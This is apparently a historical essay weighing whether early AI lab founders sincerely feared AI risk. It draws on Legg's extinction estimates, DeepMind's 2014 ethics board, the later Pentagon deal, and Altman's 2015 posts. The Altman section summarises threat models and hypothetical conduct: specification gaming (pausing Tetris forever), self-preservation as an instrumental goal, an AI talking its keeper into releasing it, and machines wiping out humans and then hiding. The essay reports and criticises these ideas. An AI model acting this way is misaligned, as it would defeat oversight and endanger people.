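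Journalists later cut most of Legg's hedges. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, The Huffington Post quoted him as saying that human extinction would probably occur and that technology would likely play a part, but left out his distinction between a year and a million years. It also called the interview recent, though Legg had given it before the sale was in prospect. *Superintelligence FAQ* includes his ranking of AI as the top risk but omits the close second. These shortened versions make Legg sound as if he was predicting doom, when he had expressed a serious but very uncertain worry.

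### How other experts answered

Kruel put similar questions to more than thirty people, most of them academics in AI or nearby fields, and Legg's dates were early but not unique among the answers. Pei Wang, who also worked on general intelligence, gave 2020, 2030 and 2050, very close to Legg's. Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, changed the question to when machines could do about 80 per cent of human jobs, and answered 2030, 2050 and 2100. The reinforcement learning researcher Michael Littman gave 2050, 2062 and 2112.

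They differed far more over extinction. Nilsson put the chance at 0.01 per cent during this century, and even the bottom of Legg's range is 500 times that. Littman's answer was "epsilon", a mathematician's term for a negligibly small quantity. But Jürgen Schmidhuber, a director of the institute in Lugano where Legg had studied, shared Legg's doubts about provable safety. He thought that attempts to ensure that all AIs would be provably friendly seemed doomed, because once a workable recipe was public, people would give such systems all sorts of goals.

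The comparison is loose. Kruel revised his questions between interviews. The later version asked about extinction within a hundred years from a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe, whereas Legg had answered about badly done AI and had chosen a period of one year himself. The interviewees were also only those who replied to an email from a blogger they didn't know. Still, the change in wording can hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold. Most AI researchers in 2011 would have thought Legg's level of worry eccentric, so he was not repeating a fashionable opinion.

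Some people around the Singularity Institute held a more extreme view than Legg's, that anyone who built advanced AGI was highly likely to end the human race by accident. Ben Goertzel, Legg's former employer, named this the "Scary Idea" in 2010 and rejected it. Legg was much more worried than Goertzel but unwilling to say that disaster was the likely result.

### Hassabis

Nothing comparable survives from Hassabis. In August 2010 he gave a lecture at the Singularity Summit titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Hodson describes it in some detail and mentions nothing in it about danger. Hassabis told the audience that researchers had tried two routes to AGI. Some had written out all the rules an intelligent system would need, but he thought the mind was too subtle for that. Others had tried to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying a computer's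 transistors to understand Microsoft Excel. He wanted to copy the brain's methods instead, such as the way it replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them.

Hassabis's first public appearance for DeepMind was a lecture on method, and it doesn't support the claim that he was warning of catastrophe from the start. The lecture is also weak evidence of what he believed, since he was there to interest Thiel and the topic suited that purpose.

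The usual story about Hassabis's early concern is set in 2012, when he visited Musk at SpaceX's rocket factory near Los Angeles. The published accounts appeared years later and differ on who raised the danger. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 article for Vanity Fair, Hassabis said that he was working on the most important project in the world, artificial superintelligence. Musk replied that this was one reason to settle Mars, as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis, amused, said that the AI would follow people there. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Hassabis brought up AI as another threat besides the wars and asteroids that Musk already wanted to escape. Musk fell silent for almost a minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind, according to Isaacson to keep watch on it.

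If Isaacson's version is right, Hassabis did talk about catastrophe before the sale to Google, but to a billionaire whose money his company could use. The warning was effective in that Musk invested because the technology frightened him. This is one of the clearest cases in the early record of a founder who could gain from being believed about the danger. It doesn't show that Hassabis was insincere, since a worried man would have said the same thing. In Dowd's version, Hassabis made little more than a joke, so the conversation is hardly evidence that he was worried.

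From 2014 Hassabis spoke as an executive of Google. In January 2015 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, whose strongest warning was of "potential pitfalls". A month later, when DeepMind published its work on Atari games in the journal *Nature*, reporters asked him about Musk's much stronger warnings. He agreed that there were risks to bear in mind but said that any technology worth worrying about was decades away. Legg had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which was then thirteen years away.

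Hassabis said much the same to the Observer, a British newspaper, in early 2016. He hoped that AI would help people master subjects such as cancer, climate change and macroeconomics. He accepted that there were legitimate risks that people should already be thinking about, but insisted that these did not include the science-fiction scenario in which intelligent machines kill their makers. Legg had given a fairly similar scenario a probability of between 5 and 50 per cent if the AI was badly done.

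Hassabis may have disagreed with his co-founder. He may also have been careful because Google had more to lose from a frightened public than DeepMind had to gain from sounding dangerous. Hodson reports that in later years researchers needed several layers of internal approval for their papers, and that the company thought it had to avoid scaring people with the prospect of AGI. Hassabis therefore had a commercial reason to sound reassuring, so his calm interviews are no more reliable as a guide to his private beliefs than a warning to an investor would be. Better evidence of early concern is that he and his co-founders made Google agree to an ethics board during the sale.

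## The ethics board DeepMind asked of Google in 2014

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in January 2014, they made Google accept an ethics board and agree to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands. They raised these awkward subjects while negotiating a sale worth several hundred million dollars. People who doubt the founders of AI laboratories tend to ask what any of them did about the danger besides warn of it, and these conditions are one example.

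A costly commitment is an act that someone without the stated belief would have had reason to avoid. Spending money is not enough by itself, because a founder who spends a million dollars on a safety conference and gets two million dollars' worth of publicity has done what an unworried founder would also do. DeepMind's demand is a costly commitment only if the founders risked losing something by making it and founders who thought AI harmless would not have made it.

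### What is known of the terms

In January 2014 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepMind had pushed for an ethics board, which would set rules for how Google could use the technology. Hassabis was still setting up the board near the end of that year, according to an MIT Technology Review profile cited in 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*.

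In a January 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Hassabis said the acquisition terms included a promise that no DeepMind technology would be used for "military or intelligence purposes". He presented this as a term that did not depend on the board, which he called an independent advisory committee.

The fullest description of the board's powers came five years after the sale. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that senior barristers in London had drafted a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which the two companies signed in the year before the acquisition. The contract gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might come to exist. Another source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest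 days".

According to the *Book review* of Mallaby's history, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to make Google agree to the board, and he reportedly bluffed during the talks to get his way. A bluff shows that he wanted the terms, but it is poor evidence that he would have given up the deal for them, since he may have threatened to walk away without meaning it.

| Claim | Evidence |
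|---|---|
| DeepMind pushed for an ethics board and Google agreed | Leak to The Information in January 2014, which Hassabis later confirmed |
| Google accepted a ban on military and intelligence use | Hassabis's own account, a year after the sale |
| A signed agreement gave the board control of AGI | One anonymous source, in Hodson's article of 2019 |
| All three founders sat on the board | Another anonymous source in the same article |
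| Suleyman was the keenest of the founders | Mallaby's book of 2026, which relies heavily on interviews with participants |
| The exact wording of the terms | No published document |

It is fairly certain that the board and the military condition existed, since Hassabis described both in public while working for Google, and Google did not contradict him. The board's power over AGI is much less certain. Hodson's source, if on DeepMind's side, had an interest in making the agreement sound strong, and nobody outside the two companies can check the text.

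### What the founders could have lost

Suppose the demand raised the chance of Google walking away by five percentage points, and DeepMind would have been worthless without the sale. The expected loss on Hassabis's shares would then have been 0.05 × $126 million, or $6.3 million. Suleyman's expected loss would have been about $1.6 million and Legg's about $1.4 million. Few people would risk that much for a belief they were pretending to hold.

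Facebook had offered more for DeepMind than Google had, and Musk also tried to buy the company, so the founders might have lost no money if Google had refused the ethics board. Accounts of their finances differ. Hodson wrote that Hassabis did not need to sell, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to support its research by designing games. Mallaby describes uncomfortable funding constraints and a Hassabis who disliked the time and effort that fundraising took. If money was tight, the founders risked more by making difficult demands of a buyer.

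The *Book review* gives reasons other than the ethics board for the founders' choice of Google over Facebook, which had offered more. Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. He also rejected Musk, who said he wanted to buy DeepMind to safeguard it for humanity, but it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel's support. Still, the founders seem to have picked the buyer that would best help them build AGI and then asked that buyer for safeguards.

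The demand for an ethics board carried some risk, but probably not much, because Google wanted the founders as well as their company, and a buyer in that position will accept many conditions. The founders could more strongly argue that they made a sacrifice by using bargaining power to get a board when they could have used it to get more money. That is plausible, though no published account records what Google would have offered instead.

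### Would an unworried founder have asked?

A founder who dismissed the risk of extinction but didn't want to take orders from Google would also have wanted a board like this one. Hodson presents the agreement largely as a way to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. Hassabis insisted on staying in London and expected DeepMind to have Google's money and computers without losing its independence. If the founders did sit on the board, they were asking Google to share power with them, which most people who sell a company would want.

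The subject of the agreement is partial evidence against this reading. Someone who merely wanted control would have cared most about budgets, hiring and products, which were going to cause arguments within months. A clause about AGI was useful only to someone who expected AGI to arrive. The founders evidently did, and thought it mattered who would be in charge when it came. But a person can expect AGI without fearing it. Whoever controlled AGI would control something of enormous value, so an ambitious founder had as much reason as a frightened one to keep it out of Google's hands.

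The military condition has a different weakness as evidence. A founder might refuse to work on weapons because he objected to narrower harms, such as killing people or helping governments spy on them, without believing that AI could cause human extinction. The condition also required little sacrifice when the founders asked for it, because DeepMind's best-known program played Atari games and no military was seeking to buy it.

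Both terms had some value in recruiting. DeepMind was competing with much larger companies for a small number of researchers, many of them from European universities, and its staff often felt more loyalty to Hassabis and his mission than to Google. That loyalty also gave him power over Google, which did not want his researchers to leave for Facebook or Apple. A promise that their work would not end up in weapons must have made the sale easier for some of them to accept, an advantage that a founder unworried about AI's risks could also have seen.

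Legg's earlier statements suggest that the agreement was not only about control and recruitment. He had argued since 2008 that whoever built the first powerful AGI should make it as safe as possible, and in 2011 he had called AI his top risk for the century. The agreement is close to what a person with those beliefs would ask of a buyer. Hassabis had left little on the record before the sale, so the demand is probably the best early evidence that he was concerned, though it would be stronger evidence if it had required him to give something up.

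### The meeting at SpaceX

Musk hosted the board's only known meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. "Ego, Fear and Money", a New York Times article from December 2023, described the meeting based on accounts from people who knew about it. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, attended, as did its chairman, Eric Schmidt. The outsiders included Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to human survival.

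DeepMind's founders told the group that they were continuing their work and knew it carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", warning that AI would spread disinformation and destroy so many jobs that the public would turn on Google. He argued that the company would have to share its wealth with people who could no longer find work. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated.

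Suleyman, the founder who had pushed hardest for the board, therefore used its meeting to talk mainly about narrower harms. This fits other reports that he, a former activist, worried more about inequality than about machines with strange goals. It also weakens any claim that the 2014 demand was simply a response to the risk of extinction. The founders had different worries, and a board with "ethics and safety" in its remit could cover all of them.

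The meeting failed partly because the participants did not trust one another. Musk and Page had already quarrelled over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity, and Page had called Musk a "speciesist" for caring. According to Isaacson's biography, Musk left the meeting convinced the council was worthless. In December he helped launch OpenAI, DeepMind's new rival, and Hoffman was among its backers. In a passage that the *Book review* quotes, Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited the two men in good faith and they had used what they learned about DeepMind against him.

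Altman had proposed a new laboratory to Musk in May, and by late June the two were discussing how to pay its researchers. Musk was therefore already considering a competitor when he hosted DeepMind's safety board at his factory. What he heard there may have made him more determined, but it did not give him the idea. Hassabis still had reason to feel deceived, perhaps more than if Musk had thought of it afterwards.

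The board's design was also flawed. Hassabis needed outsiders who understood AI and were important enough for Google to listen to, and such people tended to have money and ambitions of their own in the field. An academic committee would have been less likely to have competing interests, but Google could have ignored it more easily.

DeepMind said very little about the board after that. When a reporter asked Hassabis about it in January 2016, he said it was internal, although he had called it independent a year earlier. In January 2017, three years after the sale, the Guardian asked in an article what had become of the board. The newspaper had repeatedly questioned both companies, but DeepMind would not say who the members were, what they discussed or even whether they had formally met.

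The secrecy may have had an innocent purpose, such as letting members speak more freely, but it also kept outsiders from knowing whether the board was working or had been abandoned. The founders presumably would have advertised the board more if they had wanted it mainly for publicity. But if they wanted it to restrain Google, they gave up public attention that could have helped.

### The attempt to leave Google's control

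In 2015 Google split into separate businesses under a new parent company, Alphabet. Late that year DeepMind's leaders began seeking a separate legal status for the company, and they kept trying for more than five years. Suleyman, who describes the effort in *The Coming Wave* (2023), wanted to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with independent trustees to look after its mission while it continued to work with Alphabet.

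The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had considered a legal structure common among nonprofit groups, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Hassabis had told his staff the month before that the talks were over. Google would keep control, and a board made up mostly of its senior executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

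This long effort is in some ways better evidence than the demand of 2014. By the time it began, the founders had sold the company and no longer had to impress a buyer. They spent years quarrelling with an employer that funded all their work, and the *Book review* says that Mallaby documents considerable tension between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, around 2017. A nonprofit structure would also have made it harder for them to get rich from DeepMind a second time. But independence would have given them more power over their research, and founders with no fear of AI often try to regain control of a company they have sold.

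One way to separate the two motives is to look at how the founders treated oversight of their own decisions, and Hodson gives an example. In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which built an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. He also created a panel of prominent outsiders to review its work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real supervision. Several people who knew of the event said Bracken had asked whether members could have the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, since its members could speak openly, with no duty of confidentiality.

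The story is second-hand, and a medical app is very different from AGI, but it suggests that Suleyman was keener to limit Google's power than his own. The promises he made on his own authority did not last either. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google took over the health division, and the partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said the contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that the change did not allow Google to use the data in its other products.

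Hassabis later explained to Mallaby the lesson he drew from the failed negotiations. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, quotes the explanation in two essays about his departure. Hassabis had at first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without depending on anyone's good intentions. He came to think that a governance board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis. He decided to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a seat "at the table", so he could help decide safety questions as they came up.

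In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner points out that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Pichai had refused him the alternative. Hassabis does seem to have been making the best of a defeat, but he also had other reasons to doubt boards. Two of the outsiders he invited onto the only board he managed to assemble later backed his rival. Turner's better objection is that an insider would face the same crisis as a board, but with no duty to disclose what happens and with shares, friendships and a self-image that depend on the company.

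### What became of the military condition

For some years the written ban on military work grew stronger. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google published its AI principles the same year, after employees had protested against a Pentagon contract. The principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google then dropped its bid for a military contract worth $10 billion.

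On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) quotes him as saying in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google's new test was whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objects that this is not a principle, because principles are meant to stop people from talking themselves into something when the benefits look large. Hassabis defended the change by arguing that Google needed to work with democratic governments so that democratic values would prevail.

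The change mattered within a year. In January 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, gave AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. At Google, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a review body, and sent it to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their own staff and never gave him an assessment.

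Google signed an agreement for classified military work on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). More than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, had sent Pichai a letter of protest the same day. On 1 May the War Department named Google among eight companies whose AI it would put on its classified networks "for lawful operational use".

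The contract is not public, so its terms come from press reports. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* says the contract rules out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance unless humans oversee them, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that legal experts think the safety clauses are not binding. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

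A signatory of the 2018 pledge could argue that selling a general model to an army is different from supporting autonomous weapons. Turner rejects that defence because Google has given up the power to find out or decide how the army uses the model. The 2014 condition leaves much less room for argument because, as Hassabis described it, it excluded all military and intelligence work, and the War Department's classified networks are plainly military. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, the model in question, and Hassabis was running the laboratory when Google signed. That weakens a defence Google might offer, that DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google's other main AI laboratory means Gemini is not what the founders meant by technology from DeepMind. Whether Google formally cancelled the condition or simply stopped observing it is not public either.

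Google still turns down some military work. Turner credits it with dropping its bid for a drone contract after an ethics review. Hassabis's influence may have prevented worse agreements that outsiders haven't heard about. That influence has probably shrunk since August, when he moved from chief executive to chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Pichai, and employees see the change as a shift of power from London to California, as Sen (2026) writes in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*.

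The staff who have objected most strongly often do so for reasons other than extinction risk. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the company's current military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) explicitly contrasts her reasons with speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Her case supports the point about the founders' demand, that a person can care a great deal about military AI without accepting the argument for catastrophic risk.

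The 2014 terms were always going to be hard to enforce because Google owned DeepMind after the sale. DeepMind could hardly sue its parent, no outsider had the right to sue, and because the text was secret, nobody could even show that Google had broken the agreement. The founders had good lawyers and must have known at least some of this. They could have asked for a published text or for an outside trustee with the power to go to court, but Google would have been more reluctant to accept either, which would have made them harder to ask for.

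None of this proves that Hassabis was insincere in 2014. People often sincerely want a promise and then fail to defend it twelve years later, under pressure from a government and an employer. His later record is better evidence of how much he would give up to keep the promise. He fought for independence for years and lost, put his name to the change of principles in 2025, and stayed when Google signed the agreement with the War Department.

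## Altman's two posts on machine intelligence in 2015

A year after DeepMind's founders tried to restrain one company with a private contract, Sam Altman argued on his personal blog that governments should restrain every company by law. He wrote two posts about superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), his term for AI that surpasses human intelligence. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, published on 25 February 2015, he explained why he feared it. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published on 2 March, he proposed regulations. He had planned to write only about regulation, but after showing drafts to a few people he realised he would have to explain the danger first.

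### Why Altman feared SMI

Altman began by calling the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He gave no probability. He ranked SMI first because it could kill everyone, though he thought some other disasters were more certain to happen, such as the release of an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate. He thought such a virus would probably leave some survivors.

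Altman thought machine intelligence was more likely to be indifferent to people than evil, and to wipe them out while pursuing some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans are using. He compared this to washing our hands, which we do without ill will toward the bacteria.

He then described how a program might end up with a dangerous goal. Developers usually give a program a "fitness function", a measure of success that it tries to maximize. Altman thought that someone would probably try "survive and reproduce" eventually, and that even if nobody did, surviving would help a program achieve many other goals. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often satisfy their fitness function in ways nobody predicted. This is the only part of the argument that he drew from his own technical experience, and it applies to ordinary software. He gave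 no example, but a program told never to lose a game of Tetris might pause the game forever.

Altman's argument about speed is weaker. He called progress in machine intelligence a double exponential function, because programs and computing power were both improving exponentially and self-improving software would do the same. But if programs and computers each become twice as good every year, together they become four times as good every year, which is still ordinary exponential growth. In a double exponential, the rate of growth also grows exponentially, as in the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. Self-improving software might follow that pattern if each improvement made the next one come faster, but Altman assumed this without arguing for it. He concluded that progress could look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", though he allowed that it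 might be so gradual that people would barely notice.

Altman thought it hard to have a strong opinion on whether superhuman machine intelligence was ten or a hundred years away. He noted that games had gone from Pong to virtual reality in forty years, but admitted that researchers had made little progress on learning and creativity. He suspected that human intelligence might come from a small number of algorithms running with a lot of computing power. If so, researchers could be completely off track or "one algorithm away".

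In a footnote to the second post, Altman suggested a way to guess when SMI would arrive. He told readers to assume that a brain has 100 trillion synapses and that the average neuron fires 5 times a second, and then to work out when computers could simulate it. He didn't multiply the numbers, but they give 5 × 10¹⁴ signals a second. That is a twentieth of Legg's estimate, and half the number of operations a second that the fastest supercomputer could do in 2008. If simulating a signal took only one operation, the hardware had been fast enough for years and only the algorithms were missing. But it could easily take many more, and Altman still thought SMI was probably decades away.

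Hassabis used the same long timescale that February to calm reporters, but Altman called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept that SMI would be very dangerous and then dismiss it as impossible or far off. The day after his second post, Altman listed famous failed forecasts in *Technology predictions*, such as Einstein's remark in 1932 that there was no sign nuclear energy would ever be obtainable. The last entry was the view that SMI is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015.

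### What came from Bostrom

Altman called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic, and most of Altman's argument appears in the book, including the claims that a machine could be indifferent to humans, that self-preservation would be useful to it, that progress could be sudden, and that the first superhuman machine intelligence would be especially important. Altman's ranking of AI above other threats was not new either. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarised Bostrom's thesis as the claim that AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

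The hand-washing comparison and the Stanford anecdote seem to be Altman's own, as do some odder passages. In one, he wrote that humans might disappear if they were no longer the fittest species, and that this would in some sense be "the system working as designed". He wanted to fight it because he was a human programmed to survive and reproduce. This is a strange argument in a warning, because it makes his objection to extinction sound like instinct rather than moral judgment.

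He also mentioned the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in such a large universe. One of his four favourite explanations was that biological life always builds machines that wipe it out and then, for some reason, make themselves undetectable. This fits badly with the rest of the post. A machine that killed its makers for their resources would presumably go on to use the resources of other planets and stars, which astronomers might be able to see. Passages like these make the post less persuasive, but they also make it read more like Altman's own thinking, since anyone writing purely for effect would probably have cut them.

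### The five proposals

Altman wrote that he generally thought technology was over-regulated, but that regulation was a good thing when the survival of humanity was in question. He wanted the US and all other governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He thought the US would need a new agency, because the government had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years. He was probably thinking of the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The rules would have to cover people who deliberately misused machine intelligence, for instance to disrupt financial markets or air traffic control, and what he called the "accident" case, in which someone develops SMI and it acts unpredictably.

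He made five proposals, in this order:

1. Observe progress. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, but would not have to disclose how they did it.
2. Require safeguards. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", developers might have to use computers with no network connection, have a human approve each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code.
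3. Build rules into the first SMI. It must not harm humanity directly or indirectly. It should detect any other SMI under development but do nothing about it. Otherwise it should have no effect on the world.
4. Give plenty of research money to groups that comply, especially those doing safety research.
5. Work out how people and SMI can live together in the long run. The most optimistic version he could think of was some kind of merger between humans and machines, and he thought this could wait.

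Altman said that his list of proposals was not nearly specific enough and was meant to start a conversation. He doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except honest mistakes, because humans would always be the weak link. He cited the "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which an AI with no outside connection talks its keeper into letting it out. He admitted that nobody knew how to build the third proposal's rules into a machine. He said that both the safeguards and the rules would need a great deal of technical research, which he wanted to start immediately.

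Altman's proposals have problems that he didn't mention. He never said what the checkpoint would measure, so a regulator could not have known when the safeguards began to apply. The third proposal, that a machine have no effect on the world except to report other machines, would be hard to enforce even if engineers knew how to carry it out. Such a machine couldn't cure a disease or earn money, so hardly any company would pay to build one.

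Altman thought SMI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but wrote that "in my opinion it is not the default case". In the first post, he had said that it might not be possible to survive SMI. He expected the measures he proposed to help only a little.

### Whom the rules would have helped

Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He didn't define either group, but his proposals suggest that the good guys were those who followed the rules, since they would get research funding. Others would struggle to raise money because he expected most venture capital firms and large technology companies to avoid breaking major laws.

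He also thought that SMI would probably come from a well-funded group of very smart people, with US companies involved in some way. In 2015 that described Google best. Inspections and safeguards would have burdened mainly Google, so anyone planning to compete with it would have welcomed them, and by May Altman was planning to do so. But his own laboratory would have had to follow the same rules, and a small organisation would have found them harder to afford than Google did. The promise that companies could keep their methods secret would have suited both Google and its competitors.

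Altman also had a reason not to want regulation, because he wanted to invest in AI. In *New RFS*, a 2014 call for start-ups that Y Combinator might fund, he had asked for AI companies and complained that too few smart people were working on AI. But he risked very little by asking governments to regulate the field. Few of Y Combinator's companies were likely to come close to superhuman machine intelligence, he wanted the rules to cause "minimal drag on innovation", and no government was about to act on a blog post. The posts are therefore weak evidence that he would give up much to reduce the danger from AI, although it was unusual for an investor in start-ups to ask for regulation.

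Sceptics have the most reason to question the fourth proposal, because a laboratory like OpenAI could have applied for the money. Altman named no sum in March. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, reported that in June he said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to research and development on AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. By GiveWell's figures, $100 billion was about 50,000 times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together spent in a year. Most of it would have had to go to companies and universities that had never worked on safety. However, Altman was speaking on stage at a conference and probably hadn't worked out the cost.

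### How his views had changed

Altman had written about AI quite differently a year earlier. In *AI* (2014), he wrote that AI "likely won't work", although he thought this was true of any new technology, and that if AGI did work, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. He didn't mention extinction or engineered viruses. His biggest question was how a computer could ever come to want something, and the best outcome he could imagine was that computers would get good at doing things while humans got good at thinking. His only hint of danger was a remark that people might not want to build conscious machines. He went slightly further in the call for start-ups, writing that smart people talked about AI with awe and fear, "both for good reasons".

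Altman publicly supported AI regulation before he published his argument for it. In a January 2015 post about economic growth, he complained that regulation was stifling innovation but said he would like to see a lot more of it in AI development.

On 16 February, nine days before the first of the two posts, Altman named AI and synthetic biology together as "two of the biggest risks" in *The Software Revolution*, without ranking them. He was writing mainly about lost jobs and the power that software gives to small groups. He wrote that it was probably already possible to make a terrible disease in a small lab, and that a few hundred people with laptops might be able to develop an AI that could end human life. When he put SMI first nine days later, he was asking whether humanity would survive, rather than what a small group could do. An engineered virus is as frightening as AI if the worry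 is small groups, but less so if the worry is that nobody will survive. He still thought the virus more certain to happen, so he had not necessarily changed his mind about either danger.

Altman's ideas about what to do changed more. In February he wrote that making dangerous knowledge illegal would not work. Two weeks later, in March, he cited a precedent for keeping such knowledge secret: the classification of SILEX, a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. In February he hoped that a good AI might stop a bad one, but under his March proposals the first superhuman machine intelligence could detect others but do nothing about them. The developers he had in mind also changed, from a few hundred people with laptops to a group with a lot of resources, which a regulator would find much easier to watch.

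Altman didn't point out any of these changes. He seems to have been working out his opinion as he wrote, which makes it hard to believe he had a prepared campaign. It is less clear why he had become so worried. Bostrom's book, published in 2014, may have persuaded him. But Musk and other famous people had begun to talk about the danger around the same time, so Altman may also have been following a fashion, or have had Musk in mind as a reader.

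### The people who read the drafts

At the end of the second post, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts and singled out "Dario Amodei (especially Dario)". He had used the same wording in a post about China on 11 February, where he explained that the person he especially thanked had provided major help. Amodei therefore probably did more than correct a few sentences. His background was in neural circuits, so he could easily have supplied the figures about synapses and firing rates, but this is a guess. His 2016 safety paper is about accidents in much the same sense as Altman's "accident" case.

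Amodei read the drafts while working at Baidu. Andrew Ng, the company's chief scientist, thought the warning pointless, so Amodei had little to gain at work from helping with it.

Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, whom Altman also thanked, had known the argument for years. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, GiveWell's staff had been discussing AI risk informally with MIRI since at least 2011. In the October 2013 discussion in which Amodei took part, one speaker was already starting a reading group for the nearly finished draft of Bostrom's book, according to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*. So Altman had readers who could correct his account of Bostrom but were unlikely to tell him that the whole idea was mistaken. Most of the others he thanked came from the start-up world. Paul Buchheit and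 Geoff Ralston were partners at Y Combinator, and Patrick Collison ran Stripe, a payments company it had funded.

### The reception in 2015

The technology site VentureBeat covered the second post the day it appeared, in *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation*. The article consists mostly of quotations from the proposals, with no comment from a critic or another expert. It mentions recent remarks on AI by Musk and Bill Gates, presenting Altman as another famous person with the same worry. The reporter traced his view to the possibility that machines could become "capable of killing people", a much milder danger than the end of humanity, and left out his opinion that a good outcome was not the default. The article included a picture of Atlas, a humanoid robot, although Altman had written that SMI did not need to be the evil machine of science fiction to kill everyone.

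Altman's post on the software revolution got a mixed response from people who already worried about AI. In *[Link] YC President Sam Altman*, a LessWrong discussion of the post, the person who shared it welcomed the mainstream interest but called Altman's strategy of keeping the good side ahead "inadequate". A commenter thought Altman sounded as if he was talking about botnets (networks of hijacked computers) rather than AGI.

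The March proposals drew a more serious objection, that regulation might give an advantage to whoever was willing to get around the rules, so it might be better for AI researchers to set up their own oversight system and then ask the government to give it legal power. Altman had already partly answered this by arguing that investors and large companies would obey the law, but that would not stop a group that worked in secret or had a foreign government's support. He relied on the agency to find such groups, but he didn't say how it would find them or what it could then do about them.

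## Altman's letters and interviews around the founding of OpenAI

Altman wrote his two posts for the public. Over the next three years he also talked about the future of AI to a billionaire he wanted as a partner, an audience of software engineers, reporters and possible recruits. These people could help him in different ways. If he mentioned a fear to people it might put off, and not only to rich people who already shared it, it would be harder to explain as salesmanship.

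Private records are useful for checking public statements because they weren't written for the public, but they aren't always candid. Altman's emails to Musk were pitches to a very rich man who had been warning about AI since 2014. They are good evidence of what Altman planned and what he thought Musk would like to hear, but weaker evidence of what Altman himself believed. Only some of the emails are public. Musk's lawyers filed ones suggesting he had been cheated, and OpenAI published others suggesting he wanted control. A diary is more revealing because its writer isn't trying to persuade anyone. Brockman's ended up in court, but nothing similar from Altman has become public.

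### The emails of May and June 2015

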